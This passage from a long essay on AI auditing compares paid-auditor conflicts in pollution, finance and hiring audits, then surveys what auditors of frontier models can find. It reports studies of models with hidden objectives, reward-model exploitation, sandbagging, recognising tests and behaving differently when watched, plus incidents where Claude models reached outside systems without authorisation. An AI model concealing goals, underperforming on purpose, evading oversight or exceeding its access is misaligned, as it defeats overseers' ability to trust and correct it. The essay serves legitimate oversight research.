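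Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers put a random half of 473 plants under new rules. Each of these plants got a randomly assigned auditor, who was paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also paid for accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to these back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate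 quarter got 35,000. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges back-checked a sample of those plants too, without warning the auditors.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the back-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. A reading in that range makes a plant look legal but not suspiciously clean.

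Across all the pollutants, auditors working under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules reduced this by 23 percentage points, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants that had not chosen them, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

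About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Plants apparently cleaned up only where an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

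The evidence that the new rules made auditors more honest is stronger than the evidence that they reduced pollution. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference in emissions, and capping the highest readings shrinks that difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping because those plants had long records of violations.

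The researchers also introduced the new rules as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests those payments helped, but the researchers did not randomise that part. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the back-checkers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. The extra auditing and pollution control cost about $1,300 per plant. The researchers tentatively put the benefit at $7,300, based mostly on uncertain estimates of the damage from pollution.

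In each of the two years, about 30% of the plants assigned to the new rules filed no audit, about the same share as under the old system.

### What carries over to AI

AI companies have almost the same conflict of interest, since they can also shop for an auditor. In Gujarat, a plant could buy a report for less than it cost to collect the evidence, which supports the auditor's warning in Federal News Network that careless firms undercut careful ones.

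Disclosure would probably not be enough. Desai sensibly wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start work, but everyone in Gujarat already knew who paid the auditors. The regulator assumed that the reports were unreliable and barely read them.

Audits of hiring programs could copy the Gujarat system quite closely because there are many employers, the main result is a number, and a second auditor can recalculate the impact ratio from the same records. Frontier models are harder to audit this way. A back-checker in Gujarat measured the same pollutant at the same outlet, but two honest evaluators can disagree about whether a model could help someone make a weapon because one of them is better at drawing out its abilities. To distinguish a dishonest report from an honest mistake, a second team would need the company to keep the tested version available and the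 first team to record its prompts and methods.

A 20% chance of a back-check also works best on auditors who file many reports. If each report has a separate 20% chance of being checked, an auditor who falsifies ten will escape every check only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). An auditor who falsifies a single report on one frontier developer will escape 80% of the time. Because there are so few frontier developers, a supervisor should recheck part of every audit.

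Random assignment would also need changes, because an environmental auditor spends about a day at a plant on each visit, while an auditor may need months to understand a frontier developer. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where it takes time to learn a client's business. Longer assignments give the auditor more time to become friendly with the client, so rechecks would matter more.

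Plants in Gujarat also knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution-control equipment that day. An AI company could similarly give the auditor a specially prepared model, and the auditor might not notice without comparing it to the one customers use.

### Enron and Wirecard

Financial auditors have worked under the same conflict for much longer. Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and losses, partly through partnerships that its finance chief ran. In 2000 its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for the company. Carl Bass, one of Andersen's experts on difficult accounting questions, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and in early 2001 Andersen removed him from its Enron work.

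Andersen therefore had someone who could see the problem, but the client had enough influence to get him removed. An AI company could do the same to an evaluator who keeps asking about a weak safeguard, particularly if the evaluator's employer also sells consulting services to the company.

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion supposedly held in bank accounts in the Philippines probably did not exist. EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. For several of those years, EY accepted documents from a trustee and from Wirecard as evidence of large cash balances instead of asking the bank directly. The Financial Times had been publishing doubts about the company since 2015. In 2019, Germany's financial regulator responded by filing a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists.

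A conflict of interest may have made EY less curious, but its basic error was accepting evidence handled by people who could forge it. An auditor checking how much computing power an AI developer used could make the same mistake by relying on the developer's own logs. Where possible, the auditor should also get records from the cloud provider or chip supplier.

These two cases show how paid auditors can fail, but they are notorious examples from an enormous number of audits, so they can't be used to estimate how often auditors fail. The Gujarat trial is much better evidence of frequency, though only for one market.

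### Whether supervision improves auditors

In 2002, after Enron and similar scandals, Congress passed a law creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect financial auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission also asked for a rule that would make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress left it out. Companies still pay their auditors. The same law restricted the consulting that auditors could do for companies they audit and put independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor, so we can learn little about the effect of inspections by simply comparing audits from before and after 2002.

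Phillip Lamoreaux made a better comparison in a 2016 study of foreign companies listed in the United States. Some countries, including China, had long refused to let the American board inspect auditors on their territory, so he could compare companies whose auditors were open to inspection with companies whose auditors were not. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating their earnings. These differences did not exist before inspections began.

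Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found in a 2020 study that share prices responded more strongly to companies' earnings announcements once the board had begun inspecting the companies' auditors. This suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

Neither study was randomised, and countries that bar foreign inspectors may also differ in other ways from those that admit them. But the studies use different evidence and their results agree, so supervision probably improves audits, even when the audited company pays.

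Inspecting auditors doesn't make their work reliably good. Inspectors from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board found that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The inspectors deliberately choose riskier audits, and missing evidence doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong, but these rates are high after two decades of inspections. Auditors can also cheat the inspectors. KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to examine, with help from former board employees it had hired, and paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

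A supervisor of AI auditors would also lack the detailed standards that the PCAOB's inspectors can hold an audit against.

### Other ways to pay

The main alternatives to the usual arrangement differ in who chooses the auditor as well as in who pays.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditee pays a fixed fee to an assigned auditor | A regulator | The company can't shop for leniency | The two can still agree side payments |
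| Companies pay into a pool | A regulator or another independent body | The auditor's income does not depend on pleasing one client | Whoever sets the fees may set them too low |
| An insurer pays | The insurer | The insurer loses money if the auditor misses a fault that leads to a claim | The insurer has little reason to look for harm it doesn't cover |
| The government pays | A public body | It can audit companies that would never volunteer | Politicians can cut the budget |

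The evidence is strongest for pooled fees, because they were part of the Gujarat package. Duflo and colleagues explain why the parts of that package depended on one another. If a central pool paid auditors but plants still chose them, plants could pick lenient ones. If the regulator assigned auditors but let the price fall below the cost of the work, auditors would skip measurements. Higher pay without back-checks might only increase auditors' profits. A government that adopted only the most convenient part could therefore gain very little.

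English councils show what can go wrong when audit fees are too low and auditors are scarce. A national body appoints auditors for nearly all councils and sets the fees, so a council can't easily shop around for an auditor. But by the deadline in September 2023, auditors had finished only about 1% of the previous financial year's audits. Low fees, a shortage of auditors and more demanding rules all contributed. AI auditing already has too few qualified people, and assigning them more fairly would not increase their number.

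Credit ratings give some indirect evidence about who should pay for audits. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake. However, investors can't easily buy an audit of an AI model, because only the developer can give an auditor deep access.

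Insurers have inspected what they insure since the nineteenth century, when American insurers began sending engineers to check steam boilers. Such inspections could work for a vendor of AI hiring tools that faces a steady risk of discrimination claims. They suit frontier developers less well because an insurance policy has a maximum payout. An insurer that covers at most $500 million of damage has little financial reason to distinguish between a model that could cause $1 billion of harm and one that could cause $100 billion.

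Public money makes most sense where an audit requires secret knowledge or the company doesn't want to buy one. For most other audits, a levy on the industry seems fairer, since the companies that create the risk would pay. The PCAOB already gets its budget from fees on listed companies and brokers, but it doesn't use the money to pay for their audits.

### What New York's hiring audits produced

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-studied law that makes companies audit algorithms. Employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

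*Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, covers the first few months. In the autumn of 2023, 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers as if they were applying for jobs there, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

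These figures do not mean that 95% of employers broke the law, because the law covers an employer only if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers with the same program can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether it is covered. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The sample also leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops and warehouses well.

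Employers also had a good reason not to publish an unflattering audit. Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, but other laws prohibit discrimination, and a published ratio of 0.60 could help a rejected applicant's lawyer. A discrimination case could cost an employer much more than the penalty for one continuing violation of Local Law 144, which is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year.

Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took its audit down before the students began searching, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the remaining reports were below 0.8, although people in the audit trade said many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that test. One would expect this pattern if employers published good results and hid bad ones, but it doesn't prove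 that they did.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Of these audits, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This conflicts less with the earlier finding than it appears to, because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios and is counted if even one is below 0.8.

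Many of the audits were weak for reasons unrelated to auditor dishonesty. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, and at least one used scores from a random number generator. An employer could also rely on data pooled from other companies, so readers often couldn't tell whether an audit's results applied to the employer that had posted it.

Missing information about applicants was an even bigger problem. Suppose a program selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.90. Another 40 applicants did not give their sex. If all 40 were women and the program rejected them, it selected 45 of 140 women, and the ratio falls to 0.64. If it selected all 40 women, the ratio rises to 1.21. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the worst case for the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing, and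 found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure drops to 28%.

Some companies still presented these audits as proof of fairness. One auditor passed tools even when it had no demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it gave a failing result. The researchers released their data, so anyone can now look for the pattern that exposed the auditors in Gujarat, where an unlikely number of results narrowly passed.

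The city rarely checked any of this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, which covered July 2023 to June 2025 and called the city's enforcement "ineffective". City officials had looked at 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The officials had not used their own written procedure or consulted the city's technology office.

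The city mostly waited for complaints and, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, received only two in two years. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the right department. Rejected applicants seldom know that a program scored them, so they would be an unreliable source of complaints even if the helpline worked.

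There is little sign that the law changed employers' conduct. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. Dropping the tools may help applicants in the city or just expose them to biased human recruiters. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 follow-up to only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, and they couldn't tell whether changes in the ratios came from the tools or the data. They knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published.

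This may improve. The city accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells clients to expect tougher enforcement generally from the department, which has a new commissioner and more money and staff. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated tools affect employees, which could supply some of the missing evidence about results.

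### Europe's platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act avoids New York's main mistake, which was letting companies quietly decide that they were exempt. Its audit duty covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designates each one by name, so a missing audit is obvious.

The platforms choose and pay their auditors, but the fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor can't have sold the platform other services on the same matters in the previous 12 months. Each report gives an opinion of positive, positive with comments, or negative. A platform that gets anything less than a positive opinion has a month to say how it will act on the auditor's recommendations, or to justify not following them. It must publish the audit and its response, though it can remove confidential details.

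The first audit reports appeared in late 2024, and there is still little good evidence on whether they have changed what platforms do. The Commission fined X in December 2025, but it had opened that case a year before the first audits came out, so the fine is not evidence of their effect. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) lists obstacles that auditors of algorithms often face, including restricted access to data and disagreement about who counts as a legitimate auditor. The platforms' published responses will at least show which recommendations each one accepted. The Commission would need to have someone repeat a sample of the auditors' work to find out whether they were honest.

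### Which features are worth copying

The independence of auditors doesn't matter much until the law settles who must be audited. An honest auditor in New York can't help applicants if the employer never hires one, and even random assignment left about 30% of the plants in Gujarat without an audit each year. For large platforms and frontier developers, regulators can practically name the companies covered, as the EU does. Thousands of employers are too many to name, so a city could instead require each one that uses a scoring tool to register it and explain any claim to be exempt, with a penalty for false statements.

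Publication should not depend on whether the audited company likes the result. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to the enforcement agency, which would keep old and new versions in one public place. The auditor could also submit the audit directly to the agency when giving it to the employer, so that the employer could not withhold it.

The evidence most clearly supports the full Gujarat package for getting auditors to report honestly. The package combines assigned auditors, adequate fees paid from a pool, and unannounced rechecks. Supervising auditors who are paid by the company they audit is the next best option, and it is much easier to introduce. Rules that only require auditors to be independent or to disclose their conflicts of interest have weaker support, because Gujarat had several such rules before the experiment and auditors still filed false reports.

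Penalties need to rise with the seriousness of the fault, but they should also apply to less serious faults. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat cut their pollution because they expected the regulator to act, while plants just over the limit had little reason to change. Public pressure can sometimes have the same effect, as it may have had on the face-analysis companies that Buolamwini and Gebru named. An employer whose hiring program nobody has heard of is unlikely to face much of that pressure, so a regulator will probably need to read the audit.

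## What auditors can establish with the access they get

A regulator who reads an audit needs to know what the company let the auditor see. The hiring program's auditor, for example, could measure women's selection rate by running applications through the program, but needed the training records to explain the rate.

### Five kinds of access

| Access | What the auditor can do | What this can establish | What it leaves open |
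|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Send prompts or test cases, and attack the safeguards | A fault exists, and roughly how often it occurs under the tested conditions | Why it occurs, and whether there are others |
| Model internals | Inspect the weights and internal activity, remove safeguards, retrain the model | What the model could do without its safeguards, and sometimes what drives an answer | Whether customers use this same model |
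| Training data | Search it for test questions, private information or harmful material | What the model could have learned | What it did learn |
| Internal documents and logs | Read test results, incident reports and records of real use | Whether the company did what it says, and whether it left out bad results | Anything nobody recorded or someone altered |
| Staff | Interview the people who built, tested and approved the system | How they made decisions, and which records are worth reading | Whether they are right, and whether they are candid |

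In an influential 2024 paper, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison. An auditor who can only query it can't easily tell whether the model lacks the knowledge, was trained to refuse, or sits behind a filter that blocks the answer. The difference matters because someone who stole the model could run it without the filter, and could probably retrain it to stop refusing.

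An auditor with a model's weights can test why it doesn't give a harmful answer. They can run the model without its filter, or train it briefly on related examples to see whether the relevant knowledge appears. They can also calculate which changes to a prompt would most increase the chance of a harmful answer, instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors should also have the documents, code and data, since these often show where to look for problems.

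Companies worry that deep access will lead to leaks. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can run these tests through a controlled connection or on the company's premises, without taking a copy of the weights. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having an AI summarise material that is too sensitive to share. A summary is weaker evidence than the material itself, because the auditor can't see what it leaves out.

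Query results can also depend heavily on wording. UK AISI, the British government's testing institute, checked whether 17 text models and six speech models would disclose that they were AI. The phrasing of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in their responses, while the choice of model explained only 10–18%. An auditor who used one standard phrasing could easily misjudge which of two models was more honest.

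### Four teams and a hidden objective

In March 2025 Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, published an experiment on how access affects what auditors can find. They gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it.

The objective concerned reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers trained the model on invented documents claiming that reward models have odd preferences, such as liking chocolate in every recipe. They then trained it to exploit many of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. The model also began to exploit preferences from the documents that the researchers had never trained it to exploit. This suggests it had acquired a general tendency to satisfy reward models' preferences, rather than just memorising a list of habits.

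Four auditing teams had three days to find a model's hidden objective, knowing only that the objective was worrying. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

The successful teams searched the training data for suspicious documents and tried prompts designed to expose hidden behavior in the model. They also had sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can often label. If a feature related to reward models is active while the model writes a recipe, for example, the auditor has good reason to search the training data for documents about reward models.

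This supports Casper and colleagues, but the experiment had only four teams. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so its failure doesn't show which mattered more. The data also made the task easier than a real audit, because it included documents describing the preferences the model was exploiting. Real training data will seldom reveal a fault so plainly, and real auditors don't know in advance that there is something to find.

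The researchers then tried eight techniques themselves, already knowing the model's hidden objective. In one, they had the model write the user's side of a conversation, where its training to conceal the objective had less effect. This technique requires only queries, but companies don't usually let customers send queries of this kind. Auditors should therefore ask which kinds of query they can make.

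### Newer tests of auditing methods

Anthropic later gave the same model to a software agent built on Claude to audit. In July 2025, the company reported that a single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now.

In 2026 Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues published AuditBench, a broader test with 56 models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and did not admit to it when asked directly. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. Tools for looking inside a model sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only sent the model a wide variety of prompts. Some tools that produced useful evidence when tested alone did not help the agent identify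 the hidden behaviour.

AuditBench weakens the assumption that more access automatically makes an audit better. An auditor who receives the weights but has no effective way to use them may learn little more than one with an ordinary account. AuditBench does not refute Casper and colleagues, however, since a human specialist might have made better use of the internal evidence.

Auditors have particular trouble detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. In December 2025 Jordan Taylor and colleagues, mostly at the British institute, reported a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and the other could not reliably identify which ones did. Querying the models failed because a sandbagging model could convincingly imitate a weaker one.

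Retraining worked better, and a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to make the sandbagging models consistently perform at their full ability. But it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an auditor who treated every improvement as proof of sandbagging would misjudge some of them. The method is therefore more useful for measuring what a model can do than for showing that it was sandbagging. It also requires a company to let the auditor retrain the model.

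### Failures too rare to find by testing

Auditors miss some faults because the faults are rare. If an auditor runs 3,000 independent trials of a model and sees no failures, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the true failure rate is below about 0.1%. This is because the chance of seeing no failures at a true rate of *p* is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.001. For any large number of trials *n* without a failure, the upper limit at the same confidence level is roughly 3/*n*.

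At 10 million uses a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 failures a day. The true number could be far smaller, or zero, and the test can't distinguish between these possibilities. To show with the same confidence that the model fails less than once a day, the auditor would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. An auditor might reach 3,000 trials by running 100 prompts 30 times each. If each prompt either always causes a failure or never does, those runs count as only 100 independent trials. The limit is then about 3%, or 300,000 failures a day. Attackers can push the failure rate above that limit because they don't choose prompts at random. Once they find a prompt that works, they can use it as often as they like.

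Anthropic has had to search for rare failures in its own models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. All four happened during hacking tests that one outside partner had built. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet.

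Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. If failures occurred independently at that rate, an auditor who ran 3,000 trials would have about a 6% chance of seeing at least one. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, so this rate is weak evidence of how often failures occur in ordinary use.

The first scan had missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while collecting material to share with METR. These transcripts contained the fourth incident. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and had Claude review those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

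That is much stronger evidence than a test with a few thousand prompts, but its strength depends on what share of incidents the search would catch. Finding all four known incidents is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a search that catches only about 47% of incidents (0.47⁴ is about 0.05). Anthropic also already knew what those four looked like. An auditor could get a better estimate by planting a few hundred realistic fake incidents in the logs and counting how many the search finds.

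Internal access can help with rare failures too. Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2025 how to forecast them from the probabilities that a model assigns to possible outputs. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a certain prompt, an auditor can calculate that chance without waiting for the answer to appear. The auditor can then use the riskiest prompts in a sample to forecast how risky the worst prompts will be in a much larger set. The forecast goes wrong if real users send prompts unlike those in the sample.

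### Models that respond to who is asking

Test results can also mislead because a model behaves differently for different people. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published a study of this with Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory. They used Claude Code, a programming tool that gives the model the user's email address.

The researchers created 280 user identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI (many of them safety researchers), invented people at the same organisations, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. Claude received the same tasks from everyone, and none of the tasks depended on who the user was.

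Compared with ordinary users, the well-known AI people made Claude 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said. Its estimate of its chance of solving a hard problem fell by 1.5 points, and it graded answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. The invented employees of AI organisations had similar but smaller effects.

Some individuals had much larger effects. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5.0 points. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests with suspicion and 8.1 points more likely to give substantive help. With Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of the AI industry, Claude was 14 points more likely to be suspicious and 13 points less likely to give substantive help. The researchers found no sign that anyone had sought different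 treatment, and think the differences were an accident of training.

Averages this small would rarely change an audit's verdict, but the effects of individual users could. If Claude treated 25% of borderline requests from ordinary users with suspicion, it would treat 39% of Bender's that way. An auditor whose name or employer the model recognises might therefore honestly report a level of caution that ordinary users never see. Using an invented identity doesn't solve the problem, because it may hide how the model treats the real people who matter most to an evaluation.

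Zhong and colleagues repeated part of the study on 24 models from six families. Askell's identity lowered confidence in 22 of them, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. The older models often mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning. GLM-4.6 did so in 64% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%, but the latest Claude and GPT models did so in fewer than 3%. Auditors who rely on a model's written reasoning would miss the effect in these latest models.

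After a pilot, the researchers scaled up the tasks that showed an effect and dropped several that didn't. The dropped tasks mostly had fairly objective answers, so the study's results probably exaggerate the effect on tests with a clear right answer. The study also mostly measured what Claude said about itself and how it graded, not how well it did important work. Auditors can deal with much of the problem by running the same test under several identities, including ordinary ones, and reporting any differences.

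It is hard to hide from a model that it is being tested. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study by Apollo Research and MATS, a research training programme. Across 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, leading models were surprisingly good at telling tests from real use. A tester with access to a model's internals can try to suppress the activity associated with recognising a test. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more.

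Auditors can also examine real use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. Krywko quotes both in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Both are right, and an auditor who has the logs and can run tests can use both methods.

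### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, with different access each time. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which covers misalignment among other risks, Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm. One limitation it lists for this argument is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

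Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic said. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

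That reassurance is weak because it diminishes as models improve. A more capable model with the same alignment training and monitoring could be dangerous, and according to METR, the methods in the report might not detect the danger.

Anthropic's private report contained examples, withheld from the public version, that led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader with only the public version would have been too confident in monitoring, one of the main safeguards.

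METR based this review on Anthropic's internal report alone. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic's feedback changed none of their conclusions. Even so, a company with a veto can keep an unfavourable review from the public, so published reviews may not be typical.

A reviewer who sees only a company's report also can't learn what the company has missed. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's security implications, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. A reviewer could not have found that gap in a report written before Anthropic noticed it.

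A year earlier, METR had agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had access to unredacted drafts, received written answers to its questions and interviewed key employees. Those models were much less capable than the later ones, so it is difficult to say how much of METR's later doubt came from better models and how much from reduced access.

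By March 2026 METR had begun to question the tests. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, METR saw five passages missing from the public version of the report and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Its main disagreement was that the model's ability to recognise tests might weaken Anthropic's evidence of good behaviour. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) went further, finding that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. Anthropic had judged the models' abilities mainly from a survey of 16 employees.

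METR examined the same subject most closely in the autumn, using extensive internal data as well as the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The private report again differed from the public one. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would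 have been more informative. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its best estimate, but omitted how close to two and how uncertain that estimate was.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers less able to check this review than earlier ones, even though METR had the deepest access for it.

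METR had negotiated the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Companies don't always redact heavily. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies took part in a pilot assessment of risks from AI agents used inside the companies. METR says they redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

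Buck Shlegeris calls it "evidence-laundering" when an assessor turns private facts into a public conclusion without stating the facts, though he doesn't mean the term as an insult. He also describes a dilemma assessors face when evidence is missing. Making a best guess rewards companies for hiding bad news, but assuming the worst can lead to a conclusion that the company's own staff know is wrong. When the rating site AI Lab Watch marked Google down for disclosing little about its security, some people at Google DeepMind found the site less credible. An assessor could avoid much of this problem by publishing two judgements, one on the likely risk and one on how well the company has supported its case. METR's October review nearly did this.

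Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk of verification, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standard claims about this risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. Training may also have taught models to do well on the tests that companies report. Cotra wants the evidence itself to be public, so that researchers can argue about it and develop standards. This is a good argument against relying on an auditor's private judgement where the science is new. It is weaker for narrower claims, such as whether a company ran a test it says it ran.

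### People, documents and the shortage of auditors

Chiodo thinks the debate about access focuses on the wrong things. He told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can do no more than one with none, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily". Staff can point out problems that an outsider would not know to look for.

He is right that auditors need people to guide them, but he exaggerates. The teams that found the hidden objective had no one to interview, and searching the training data helped them succeed. Anthropic discovered its fourth incident because it was gathering transcripts for METR. Employees can also be wrong, or afraid to speak after a case like the dismissals at OpenAI. The survey of 16 Anthropic employees shows that opinions from inside a company can be weak evidence. Interviews are most useful for deciding which records to examine, and auditors can then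 use those records to check what they were told.

Interviews also take time from experts who are in short supply. Chiodo argues that an audit team has to match the development team role for role, because auditors can't audit a role they don't understand. An audit team with no specialist in training data, for example, might not notice that an engineer's explanation of a filter makes no sense. Applying this rule strictly would make audits of frontier developers nearly impossible.

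The rule is more practical if an auditor needs each skill only for the part of the audit that depends on it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit firms form consortia or hire subcontractors when they lack expertise. One specialist in biological weapons could then work on audits of several developers in a year. But consortia don't create specialists, and a few weeks on each audit would be too little for the higher assurance levels, where auditors stay for years.

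AI can do some of the reading when there are too many transcripts for people to review, such as the 9.2 million that Anthropic flagged. But Anthropic used its own model to look for misconduct by its own models, so the search would have consistently missed any kind of misbehaviour that Claude tends to overlook. An outside auditor could repeat part of the review with another company's model and have people read a random sample of the transcripts that the first scan discarded.

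## Who answers when an audited system does harm

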